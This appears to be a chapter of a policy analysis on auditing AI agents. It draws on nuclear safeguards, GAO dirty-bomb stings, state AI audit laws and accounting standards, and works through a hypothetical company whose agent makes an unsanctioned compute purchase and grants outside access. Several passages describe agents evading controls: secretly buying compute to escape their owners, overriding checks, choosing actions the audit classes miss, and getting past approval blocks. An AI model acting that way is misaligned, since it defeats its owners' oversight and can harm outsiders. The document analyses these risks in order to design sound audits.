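The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can refuse it. By December 2021, 152 states had signed it and 138 had put it into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

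### Small purchases of dangerous material

A threshold based on hazard can also fail if officials apply it to each purchase separately. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many states license buyers of the radioactive materials that hospitals and industry use. Terrorists could use some of these materials in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread them. Investigators from GAO, the US audit agency whose manual appeared earlier, posed as buyers in three rounds of tests.

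In the first sting, which GAO reported in 2007, investigators posed as businessmen from West Virginia. They applied for a licence using only a post office box, a phone number and a fax machine, according to PBS NewsHour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007). The NRC issued the licence, and the investigators altered it and got commitments from sellers to supply a dangerous quantity of radioactive material.

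In the first half of 2015, GAO applied for licences in the names of three fictitious companies, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that the controls worked in two cases, but in the third the investigators obtained a licence and again got commitments from sellers. In the latest tests, investigators used forged licences to buy material from two sellers and had both shipments delivered, the second by March 2022. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the investigators refused the shipments on arrival, so the material never left the control of the shipper or seller.

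Each purchase was too small to trigger the stricter checks, so the sellers did not have to confirm the licences with a regulator. Several such purchases could have added up to an amount large enough to require those checks. The national tracking system did not cover these smaller quantities, so it could not have shown the total. Under the IAEA's formula, by contrast, inspectors count a diversion from several groups of items towards a single threshold.

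GAO did not publish the prices, but they were presumably tiny compared with the possible harm. It estimated that a dirty bomb made with one such quantity could cause billions of dollars in damage, and that evacuations could lead to hundreds of deaths. The NRC did not think this justified emergency rules, because it considered only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. GAO pointed to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved an even smaller quantity and cost $156 million in cleanup and other expenses. The NRC was already working on a rule that would make sellers verify these licences, but did not expect to finish it before the end of 2023.

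One foreign seller checked a forged licence with the state regulator, though US rules did not require it to, and GAO abandoned that purchase. This check would probably have been more useful than sampling the two US sellers' accounts, where an auditor would have found real invoices, real payments and copies of licences that looked valid.

### Why an AI agent is harder to inspect

Safeguards work partly because nuclear material is physical. If an operator removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, inspectors can measure the loss. But an agent can copy a password or a customer database and leave the original intact. Inspectors can also use a seal to show that nobody has opened a container, but auditors can't seal an agent in the same way because it has to keep taking new actions to do its job.

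The routes to a nuclear weapon are also limited enough for specialists to map in advance. An agent with access to email, payments and the internet has many more options, and it may be able to reuse methods that other agents find. There may also be less time to respond. Inspectors assume that a state would need about a week even with the most quickly usable material, while hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours.

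The IAEA depends on the agreement of the states it inspects, but a company's owners can let an auditor see every log and account they control. The owners may still not know about an account that an agent opened elsewhere.

The threshold is the hardest part of nuclear safeguards to copy. States have accepted 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, so inspectors can calculate how many containers hold that much. No comparable unit exists for the harm that could come from a computing account, a contract or a message. Even for a familiar radioactive material, GAO and the NRC disagreed about which harms to count. An auditor who doesn't know how many of an agent's actions it would take to cause a catastrophe has to assume that one might be enough, and in that case the formula requires examining nearly all of them.

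## Audits of AI developers

Illinois has come closest to setting a threshold of this kind for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. From 2028, it will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors to check how they manage these risks.

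Auditing an AI developer's safety practices is different from auditing what AI agents do in an ordinary company. The example company uses AI agents for purchasing but doesn't train AI models. Even if the developer of the agents' model had just passed an audit, the developer's auditors would have had no reason to look at the $4,800 payment or the contract that gave an outsider access.

### The Illinois audit

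Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety act on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large developers, and the first of the three to require an annual independent audit. The audit requirement will apply from January 2028 to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

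The threshold counts harm to anyone, not just to investors. In the earlier example, a payment with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm could be immaterial to investors, although that harm would be ten times the Illinois threshold for property damage. But the Act covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and its definitions don't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so an auditor might still dismiss a 0.1% chance.

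The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. An agent that secretly bought computing capacity to escape its owners' control might meet the third condition.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under one section of the Act. The developer's main duty is to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any "material deviations" and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

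These terms resemble those of financial auditing, but the Act doesn't define a material deviation. It requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and describe their methods, but gives no rule for choosing what to test. The section on audits doesn't mention single high-stakes actions. An auditor could still ask for logs of what agents did, because the Act grants access to all "reasonably necessary" materials.

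The Act's incident-reporting rules come closer to covering single actions. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A single event can qualify, whatever its financial cost. However, most of the definition applies only after someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. As far as is known, the break-ins of mid-2026 injured nobody, so they would have counted only under this exception, if at all.

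The duty to report incidents is also in a different section from the one auditors must check. Auditors would examine whether the developer follows its own process for identifying and responding to incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to confirm that the developer reported each incident to the state.

### California's auditors and the White House accord

Two California laws became final on 9 September 2026. They regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

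The definition in an earlier draft of the companion law would have had auditors assess whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final wording focuses on how the company controls the system rather than how the system performs.

Unlike the Illinois Act, AB 1405 isn't limited to large developers. If California later required ordinary companies to keep certain controls over their AI purchasing agents, AB 1405 would cover audits of those controls. The auditor would have to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but neither California law sets a rule for selecting items or mentions single high-stakes actions.

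AB 1405 could at least make such gaps easier to see. A registered auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. An auditor who couldn't read an agent's messages would probably have to disclose this. Licensed accountants do not have to follow the law's list of report contents if they address the same subject matter and meet their profession's standards.

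Under SB 813, the state must set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Companies still have some incentive to use it, because a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone claims that a company's AI caused harm. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the news service MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that more rules were likely.

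The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It again focuses on procedures, and because it has no legal force, a company would not break any law by dismissing its auditor.

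### Proposals for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more extensive audits, in which outside experts would examine the whole company using information that it does not publish. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes harm to outsiders from a system that pursues the wrong goal, which could describe either of the example agent's actions.

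The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At level 2, they have more access and look at risks across the company. Bodkin and colleagues say a level 2 audit takes at least several months and gives auditors authority to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

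At level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. That would be much better than trusting managers' statements, but the levels do not measure the chance of finding one harmful action. In an AI-run company, staff could answer every question honestly and still repeat something false that an agent had told them.

The timing of these audits would suit AI agents better than an annual review. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it expire automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold. Their eight design principles don't include a rule for choosing which individual actions to examine.

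A developer could also set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that the team's head assess the company's risks and draft a plan of what to audit, which the board would approve. This would give the board considerable influence over what counts as important, even though the proposal is mainly concerned with catastrophic harm.

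The team could audit the AI models, the systems around them or the company's governance. In a systems audit, it would test whether access controls, logs and monitoring work in live operation, and it could use an agent's actions as evidence. For example, the team might take a payment from the bank's records and check whether the agent's log shows it. This might reveal that the log was incomplete, but Gomez and colleagues do not propose searching for every action that could be catastrophic.

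The comprehension audits described earlier, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would test people instead. Each audit would cover one "contribution" to AI research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model. The proposal defines a contribution by its purpose and effect, not its size, so a small change can matter as much as the output of hundreds of agents. If nobody can explain an important part of a contribution, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until someone can.

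The auditors would choose some contributions for their importance or novelty, some because data suggests that people hardly reviewed them, and some at random. They could drop a contribution after studying it, but only if they wrote down why, and they could not drop one drawn at random. This is sensible, because otherwise an auditor might study a dangerous item and drop it without anyone knowing.

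The chance of finding a single dangerous contribution can depend heavily on how well the auditors judge which contributions are important. Suppose a developer produces 500 contributions in a quarter, one of which has a dangerous flaw, and the auditors have time to check 17. If they choose all 17 at random, they have a 3.4% chance of picking the dangerous one. If they choose ten for importance and seven at random, and there is an even chance that the dangerous one is among the ten, the total chance rises to about 51%. But if the dangerous one looks too unimportant to be among the ten, the chance is only 1.4%.

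Comprehension audits would probably miss an unsanctioned action that nobody noticed. Bodkin and colleagues hold people responsible for work they directed and whose results they accepted. If an agent opened an account nobody had asked for, auditors might have no such person to question.

### What accountants say about companies that use agents

Financial auditors have started to advise ordinary companies on AI agents. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) addresses managers whose companies use agents to help prepare their accounts. KPMG sells both audits and advice on AI, so it benefits if companies adopt agents and pay for help controlling them. Its warnings are still useful because they describe ways ordinary accounting controls could fail.

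In one of its examples, an agent performs a three-way match, a common check that an order, a delivery record and an invoice agree. At the example company, the agent could have ordered the computing capacity itself. The three documents would then agree, and the payment would pass even though the owners never authorised the account.

KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes or override controls to finish a task. It also warns that agents may combine roles that companies usually separate, and that those running on the same model may have the same flaw. Agents that use a shared account also make it harder to trace who did what.

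KPMG recommends giving each agent only the access it needs, keeping a central list of agents and their owners, and making sure people can trace an agent's actions and stop it. It suggests that managers ask to what extent, "if any", logs of agents' key actions are available, so it seems to expect that some companies have none.

The problem remains when a company buys agents from an outside supplier. Suppliers often provide a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting. KPMG says a standard report may not cover the risks from agents, and that a supplier's AI certification generally doesn't address the risks relevant to controls over financial reporting.

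KPMG's guidance would help with the $4,800 payment if someone used the logs to look for dangerous purchases. But the guidance is about reliable financial reporting, and it doesn't discuss materiality, sampling or what an auditor should do about a high-stakes action that the agent recorded correctly.

Official guidance is also limited, and the PCAOB's is still only planned. Bodkin and colleagues point out that US bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of using models in 2026 but left out generative AI and AI agents because they were "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have some of the most developed rules for checking models, but because this guidance doesn't cover AI agents, other companies can't borrow a ready-made method from them.

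### Procedures or individual actions

None of the measures described here requires an auditor to search for a single high-stakes action. They differ mainly in what they cover and whose harm counts.

| Measure | What it would assess | Whose harm counts | Are individual agent actions in scope? | How to select items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | A developer's compliance with its safety duties | The public's, above a fixed threshold | Only as possible evidence | The auditor decides |
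| California laws | Controls needed to comply with state law | Depends on the law concerned | Only as possible evidence | Industry standards, if suitable ones exist |
| Brundage and colleagues | A developer's safety and security claims and practices | Users' and the public's | Possibly, through monitoring | The auditor decides |
| Gomez and colleagues | A developer's models, systems and governance | Mainly the public's | As evidence that controls work | By risk, in a plan the board approves |
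| Bodkin and colleagues | Staff's understanding of AI-assisted research | The public's, through unsafe AI development | Only as part of a research contribution | By importance, by warning signs and at random |
| KPMG | Controls over agents in financial reporting | Mainly that of people who rely on the accounts | Through logs of key actions | No guidance |

Auditors have good reasons to concentrate on procedures. Gomez and colleagues point out that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, as users discover ways around its safeguards and developers change its design. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. Logs and access controls change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary IT experience already know much of what they need to test them.

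A control can also apply to all 400,000 of the example company's payments, including those outside the auditor's sample. A working control blocks a dangerous payment before it causes harm. Finding that the company has no such control would be more useful than checking another 60 payments.

A control can pass a sound audit and still let a dangerous action through. Suppose an auditor attempts 300 fake dangerous purchases and the control blocks them all. By the rule of three, the control could miss up to 1% of such purchases. If the company's agents made ten real attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded could be as high as 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 attempts, it could be 63%. Both figures assume the attempts are independent and resemble the tests. An agent that learned from its failures would be more likely to succeed.

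People can also follow a procedure and still make the wrong decision. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. An auditor who checked only whether staff had responded to the alert might have found nothing wrong. A developer in Illinois could also make one catastrophic mistake while substantially complying with its framework. The auditor could call that mistake a material deviation only if they found it.

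An auditor who tests the control can estimate what share of dangerous actions might get through, but can't learn from the test how many the agents attempted or whether any succeeded. That would require a record of individual actions and a way to decide which were dangerous.

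## The example company audited again by consequence

Suppose the owners of the example company want the next audit to cover the possible consequences of their agents' actions as well as the accounts. The company still makes 400,000 payments a year. Its agent again makes the $4,800 payment for computing capacity and signs the free contract that gives an outsider access. The auditor adds a new set of tests to the ordinary audit. The figures for these tests are also hypothetical.

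### Sorting actions by what they could do

The new tests start from actions instead of the possible misstatements that an ordinary audit plan starts from. One payment can involve several actions. The agent that spent $4,800 also opened an account and accepted a supplier's terms. For each action, the auditor checks whether someone entitled to authorise it did so, even if the accounts are right.

To answer that, the auditor needs a written record of what the owners allow that is more specific than the $5,000 spending limit. The owners might write that agents can reorder from a list of known suppliers, but a person must approve any new account. Some owners may find they had never decided what to allow.

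The auditor then sorts the actions into classes by consequence.

| Class | Example | Record the agent does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be undone | Ordering a dangerous chemical | The supplier's delivery records |
| Binds the company | Signing a contract or accepting terms online | The other party's copy |
| Gives an outsider access | Creating a login for a contractor | Access logs kept outside the company |
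| Sends assets to a new recipient | Paying a supplier for the first time | Data from the bank |
| Changes permissions or logs | Raising an agent's spending limit | Access logs kept outside the company |

An action's class doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. A first payment of $5 to a new supplier is in a top class, but the monthly rent is not. The $4,800 payment is in the fourth class, and the contract is in both the second and the third.

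Broad classes can hide unusual actions. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied a multinational company's purchasing log, with about 1.6 million events from 251,734 purchases. The log has 42 kinds of step, such as recording an invoice. They divided these into 668 distinct situations by type of item, invoice rules, value and whether a person or a system acted, and counted how often each situation led to each next step. Even in a log this large, combinations of situation and next step with fewer than 1,000 examples made up 12.5% of the total.

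Those combinations were rare but not necessarily dangerous. Still, an auditor who knows only that an agent "changed an order" may miss that this kind of agent almost never changes that kind of order. The next step was hardest to predict after a change to purchase approvals, which is another reason to put permission changes in their own class.

### Starting from records the agents do not control

The auditor next needs a list of everything that belongs in each class. The auditor gets the payments from the bank, the contract terms from the other parties, and a list of logins from whoever hosts the company's systems. The ledger is a poor place to start because an agent keeps it.

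The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, supports this choice. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An agent that downloads the bank statement and passes it on could delete a line first.

Auditors now have to consider that risk. When a company gives them electronic information that came from outside, they must find out how the company handled it and test either the information or the controls over it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if they conclude there is at most a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. They would find it hard to conclude that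 about a file that has passed through the agent under audit, so it is simpler to ask the bank.

Suppose the bank lists 400,012 payments and the ledger 400,000. The auditor looks at the 12 extra payments first. The $4,800 payment appears in both lists, but the bank data shows that the company had never paid this supplier before. The auditor looks for the contract by checking which agreement justifies each login. An outsider's login can lead to the contract even if the agent never entered it in the register.

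Some actions would still be missing from these records. If the agent had opened a second account with a cloud supplier the company already used, the bank data would show a familiar recipient. The auditor would have to ask that supplier for every account in the company's name, much as Andersen could have asked Barclays about side agreements. A free account with a service that nobody at the company knows about might not appear in any of the records.

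A reviewer can have the right record and still miss the problem in it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what auditors can learn from an agent's settings before it runs, from a partial log while it runs, and from the finished log. The settings can only show whether the agent has permissions it doesn't need. A language model was only slightly better at finding these than a rule that flagged every permission. It scored about 0.70 against 0.60 on a measure that rewards finding unnecessary permissions and penalises false alarms.

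An auditor can try to predict from a partial log whether the agent will fail. On customer service tasks, no method scored as high as 0.70 at any point in the run, and a score of 0.50 is no better than chance. An auditor with a finished log can look for the step that caused a failure. On 126 failed runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 picked the right step only 45% to 50% of the time.

Most of these runs failed at their task, so an unsanctioned purchase might be easier or harder to spot than the decisive steps in them. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a low score may mean that the record lacks the information or that the method can't find it. High scores can mislead too. In one set of agent settings, the necessary permission always came first, so a rule that used only the order got a perfect score. Still, the models in the last test missed the decisive step about half the time, even with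 the information that something had gone wrong. An auditor who reads an agent's log with no reason to suspect the agent may well do worse.

### Examining every item in the top classes

In the example, the bank and the other parties identify 2,000 payments and 300 contracts that belong in the top classes. The auditor examines all of them and samples the rest.

Existing standards allow this. The sampling rules in paragraphs .07 and .21 of the PCAOB's AS 2315 call for full examination wherever an auditor can't justify the risk of sampling. PCAOB rules on audit evidence also let auditors examine every item in one part of a population, or pick items because they are suspicious, unusual or particularly prone to risk.

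But these paragraphs are about finding misstatements in accounts, so they don't require an auditor to examine every dangerous action. The free contract may not appear in any account. A company could reasonably refuse to pay for the extra work as part of an ordinary audit, so the owners would need to order it separately.

The ordinary sample barely shrinks. If the 2,000 payments are worth $4 million, the auditor samples the remaining $156 million and selects 624 payments instead of 640. The auditor can't skip this sample, because specially chosen items are not a reliable guide to the others. Finding three unauthorised accounts among 2,000 new recipients would not show how many problems there are among the other 398,000 payments.

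The chance of catching the $4,800 payment improves much more. Data obtained directly from the bank will almost certainly include it. Suppose the auditor has an 80% chance of putting it in a top class, and the reviewer then has a 50% chance of recognising the problem. The chance of detection is 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%, compared with 0.43% in the original audit. The guess for recognition is higher than the earlier 25% because the reviewer now asks whether the owners approved this account, as well as whether the invoice matches the payment. At 25%, the chance of detection would still be 20%.

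Even if the auditor finds the account, the company's financial statements may be correct and the audit opinion favourable. The auditor therefore needs to give the owners a second report that lists every unsanctioned high-stakes action, whatever its amount. In it, the auditor should state whether anyone can still reverse each action and which records the auditor could not get.

US law requires auditors to tell the audit committee about most illegal acts, however small, but renting a server is legal, so the owners would have to write a duty to report such actions into their agreement with the auditor. They should ask to be told immediately, and agree in advance whom the auditor may warn outside the company.

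### When a review is worth its cost

An auditor can use a simple rule to decide which actions to review. A review is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, r is the chance that the review averts the harm, L is the loss if the harm happens, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose p is one in a million, r is one half and c is $50. The loss at which the review breaks even is:

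L = c / (p × r) = $50 / (0.000001 × 0.5) = $100 million

The auditor should therefore review the action if it could do more than $100 million of harm. A server that someone could use to attack hospitals might meet that test, but an order for too much printer paper would not.

At $50 per review, checking all 400,000 payments would cost $20 million, the company's entire pre-tax income. Checking only the 2,000 payments and 300 contracts would cost $115,000, or about 0.6% of that income. If the company also makes 700 changes a year to permissions and logs, reviewing those would add $35,000.

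Whether the $115,000 is worth spending depends on whose losses count. Suppose the worst action could do $10 billion of harm and a review has an even chance of averting it. For society, the reviews are worth their cost if the chance that the 2,300 items include such an action is above one in 43,000. The owners can lose only the $200 million that their company is worth. For them, the chance would have to be above one in 870, even if investigators were sure to trace the harm back to the company. Owners who consider only their own money will probably review too little, so a regulator might have to require these reviews.

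The reviews could also catch ordinary fraud, which gives owners another reason to pay for them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) gives the median loss as $104,000. Preventing one such fraud a year would cover about 90% of the $115,000.

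### Screening all 400,000 payments

The auditor could instead have software read every payment, which would remove the risk of putting a dangerous one in the wrong class. But at the 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, the software would wrongly flag about 4,000 payments. Following up those alerts at $50 each would cost $200,000, more than reviewing every payment and contract in the top classes, and at most one alert would be real. For one alert in ten to be real, the software could wrongly flag only nine of the 400,000 payments, a rate of about 0.002%.

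In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested AI auditors on simulated workplace tasks. An auditor that checked every action detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. One that checked only selected actions detected 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore probably not pessimistic.

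The PCAOB's recent rules on "technology-assisted analysis" cover this kind of software. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), a test of a whole population may flag "dozens or even hundreds of items". The auditor must investigate whether these items indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting, but can sometimes investigate similar items as a group. With 4,000 alerts, an auditor would be strongly tempted to group them, and a group of 500 small software purchases could easily hide the one that matters.

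The rules don't require auditors to use such software. Some commenters on the proposal asked whether testing every item would be enough evidence by itself if the test raised no alerts. The PCAOB declined to say, because the answer depends on the circumstances. For the example company, it would depend on whether the software checked for the right thing.

Software is more useful for questions of fact. In one of the SEC notice's examples, an analysis of purchasing data measures how much a company pays new suppliers and matches each payment with an approved order and an invoice. A program can tell with very few mistakes whether a recipient is new, but deciding whether a purchase is dangerous takes judgement. The auditor could therefore have software sort payments into the classes and people review those in the top classes.

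The software could also flag only the most suspicious of the other 398,000 payments. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, this would produce about 200 alerts and cost $10,000, although the stricter setting would miss more real problems.

### Guesses, gaps and rising costs

Nobody knows the true value of p. If it could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, the break-even loss ranges from $1 million to $10 billion. An auditor who wanted less work could choose numbers that justified almost any scope. L is just as uncertain when an action's harm depends on what someone else does later.

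The rule is still useful for comparing actions. An auditor doesn't need exact numbers to see that a first payment to a computing supplier deserves more attention than the thirtieth payment to a landlord. The owners could also limit the auditor's discretion by fixing the classes before the year begins and requiring a review of everything in them. Fixing the classes in advance would be much like the IAEA fixing its threshold in kilograms. The auditor can measure part of r by adding harmless fake requests to the real ones and counting how many of the fakes the reviewers catch.

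A more serious problem is that the classes cover only what somebody thought of. At the biotechnology company mentioned earlier, an order for a dangerous chemical would look routine if nobody had listed that chemical as dangerous. An agent that knew the classes could deliberately choose an action they don't cover.

A random sample of the remaining payments would probably reveal such a gap only if the gap affected many of them. When a review or another company's incident reveals a new kind of dangerous action, the auditor should add a class for it and search the old records again. The search will work only if the company kept detailed enough records.

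Costs also rise as agents do more. If the company's agents make ten times as many payments and contracts, reviewing the top classes costs $1.15 million, or almost 6% of pre-tax income if profits stay the same. The figure of $50 per review is also optimistic, since a lawyer might need hours to read a contract. At $500 each, reviewing the 300 contracts would cost $150,000 instead of $15,000. Other items may need review by a chemist or a computer security expert.

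Limiting what agents can do may be cheaper. If they can pay only suppliers on an approved list, far fewer payments will go to new recipients. The company loses some flexibility but has fewer dangerous actions to review.

### Approval before an action and review soon after it

Even a perfect review can't avert harm that has already happened. The $4,800 pays for about ten days on an eight-chip server. Suppose the harm happens at the end of those ten days. An auditor who reviews everything on the last day of the year is in time only if the agent made the payment in the last ten days, which is a 2.7% chance. If the auditor recognises half of the harmful payments, r falls from 50% to about 1.4%.

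The table shows how this changes the break-even loss, with the same p of one in a million and cost of $50. The figures hold if the agent is equally likely to act on any day and the review itself takes no time.

| When the review happens | Break-even loss if harm follows in ten days | Break-even loss if harm follows in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $3.65 billion | $36.5 billion |
| Once a quarter | about $910 million | about $9.1 billion |
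| Once a month | about $300 million | about $3 billion |
| Once a week | $100 million | $700 million |
| Before the action | $100 million | $100 million |

A yearly review is therefore a poor way to prevent harm that follows quickly, even if it costs only $50 an item. Real audits are even slower, because auditors do much of the work after the year ends.

Late discovery is more useful against ordinary fraud, because the losses usually build up over time. The typical case in the ACFE's study lasted 12 months before detection. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Stopping a fraud after a year can still save a lot of money. If someone has already used the server to attack a hospital, closing the account does much less good.

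Folsom Local News also reports that 43% of the frauds were discovered after a tip, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. An AI-run company has few employees to notice and report something odd, so regular checks are more important there.

For the top classes, it is safest for a person to approve each action before the agent can carry it out. The bank could refuse a first payment to any new recipient until that person confirms it, and the company's systems could hold new logins for the same approval. The agent must not be able to switch off these blocks. Another copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for the person because it may miss the same problems.

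Requiring approval for everything would cost too much. Pal and Bhattacharya simulated software that handled purchases by itself but called in a person when a situation was rare, unpredictable or high in value. At one setting, the software could handle 72.2% of steps without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases from start to finish. When they tried this setting on later purchases, a person had to step in 2.26 times per purchase on average.

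If each of the example company's payments needed that much attention, people would have to make about 900,000 decisions a year. At $5 each, that would cost $4.5 million, more than a fifth of pre-tax income. These numbers may not apply to AI agents, because the log records the work of people and conventional software. Risk in the simulation also depended largely on value, so a $4,800 payment would probably have counted as less risky than a large routine one.

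Approval is practical if it is limited to the top classes. The 2,000 payments, 300 contracts and 700 changes to permissions and logs come to 3,000 actions a year, or about 12 each working day, so one person could spend half an hour on each. Most of the review budget would then go to approvals before the action, and the auditor would not have to repeat every one.

The person may start approving requests without reading them, especially if months go by without a bad one. They may also rely on the agent's own description of what it wants to buy. They should be able to see the supplier's documents and contact the supplier directly. The auditor's fake requests would help show whether they are paying attention.

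Some harm will come from actions that looked safe when someone approved them. For example, the owners might approve a contractor's login, and two months later the contractor might start copying the customer database. The company needs software that checks access logs and bank data every day, and someone available to respond to the alerts. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so that person also needs the authority to stop an agent while they investigate.

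The yearly audit can then test whether these safeguards worked. Software can compare every top-class action in the bank data and access logs with the approvals, and flag any action that nobody approved beforehand. This test should raise few false alarms, because it compares names and dates and doesn't have to judge what is dangerous. If it finds eight unapproved actions among the 3,000, the auditor can investigate each one thoroughly and find out how the agent got past the block. The auditor should tell the owners about the gap immediately, because an agent could use it again long before the next audit.
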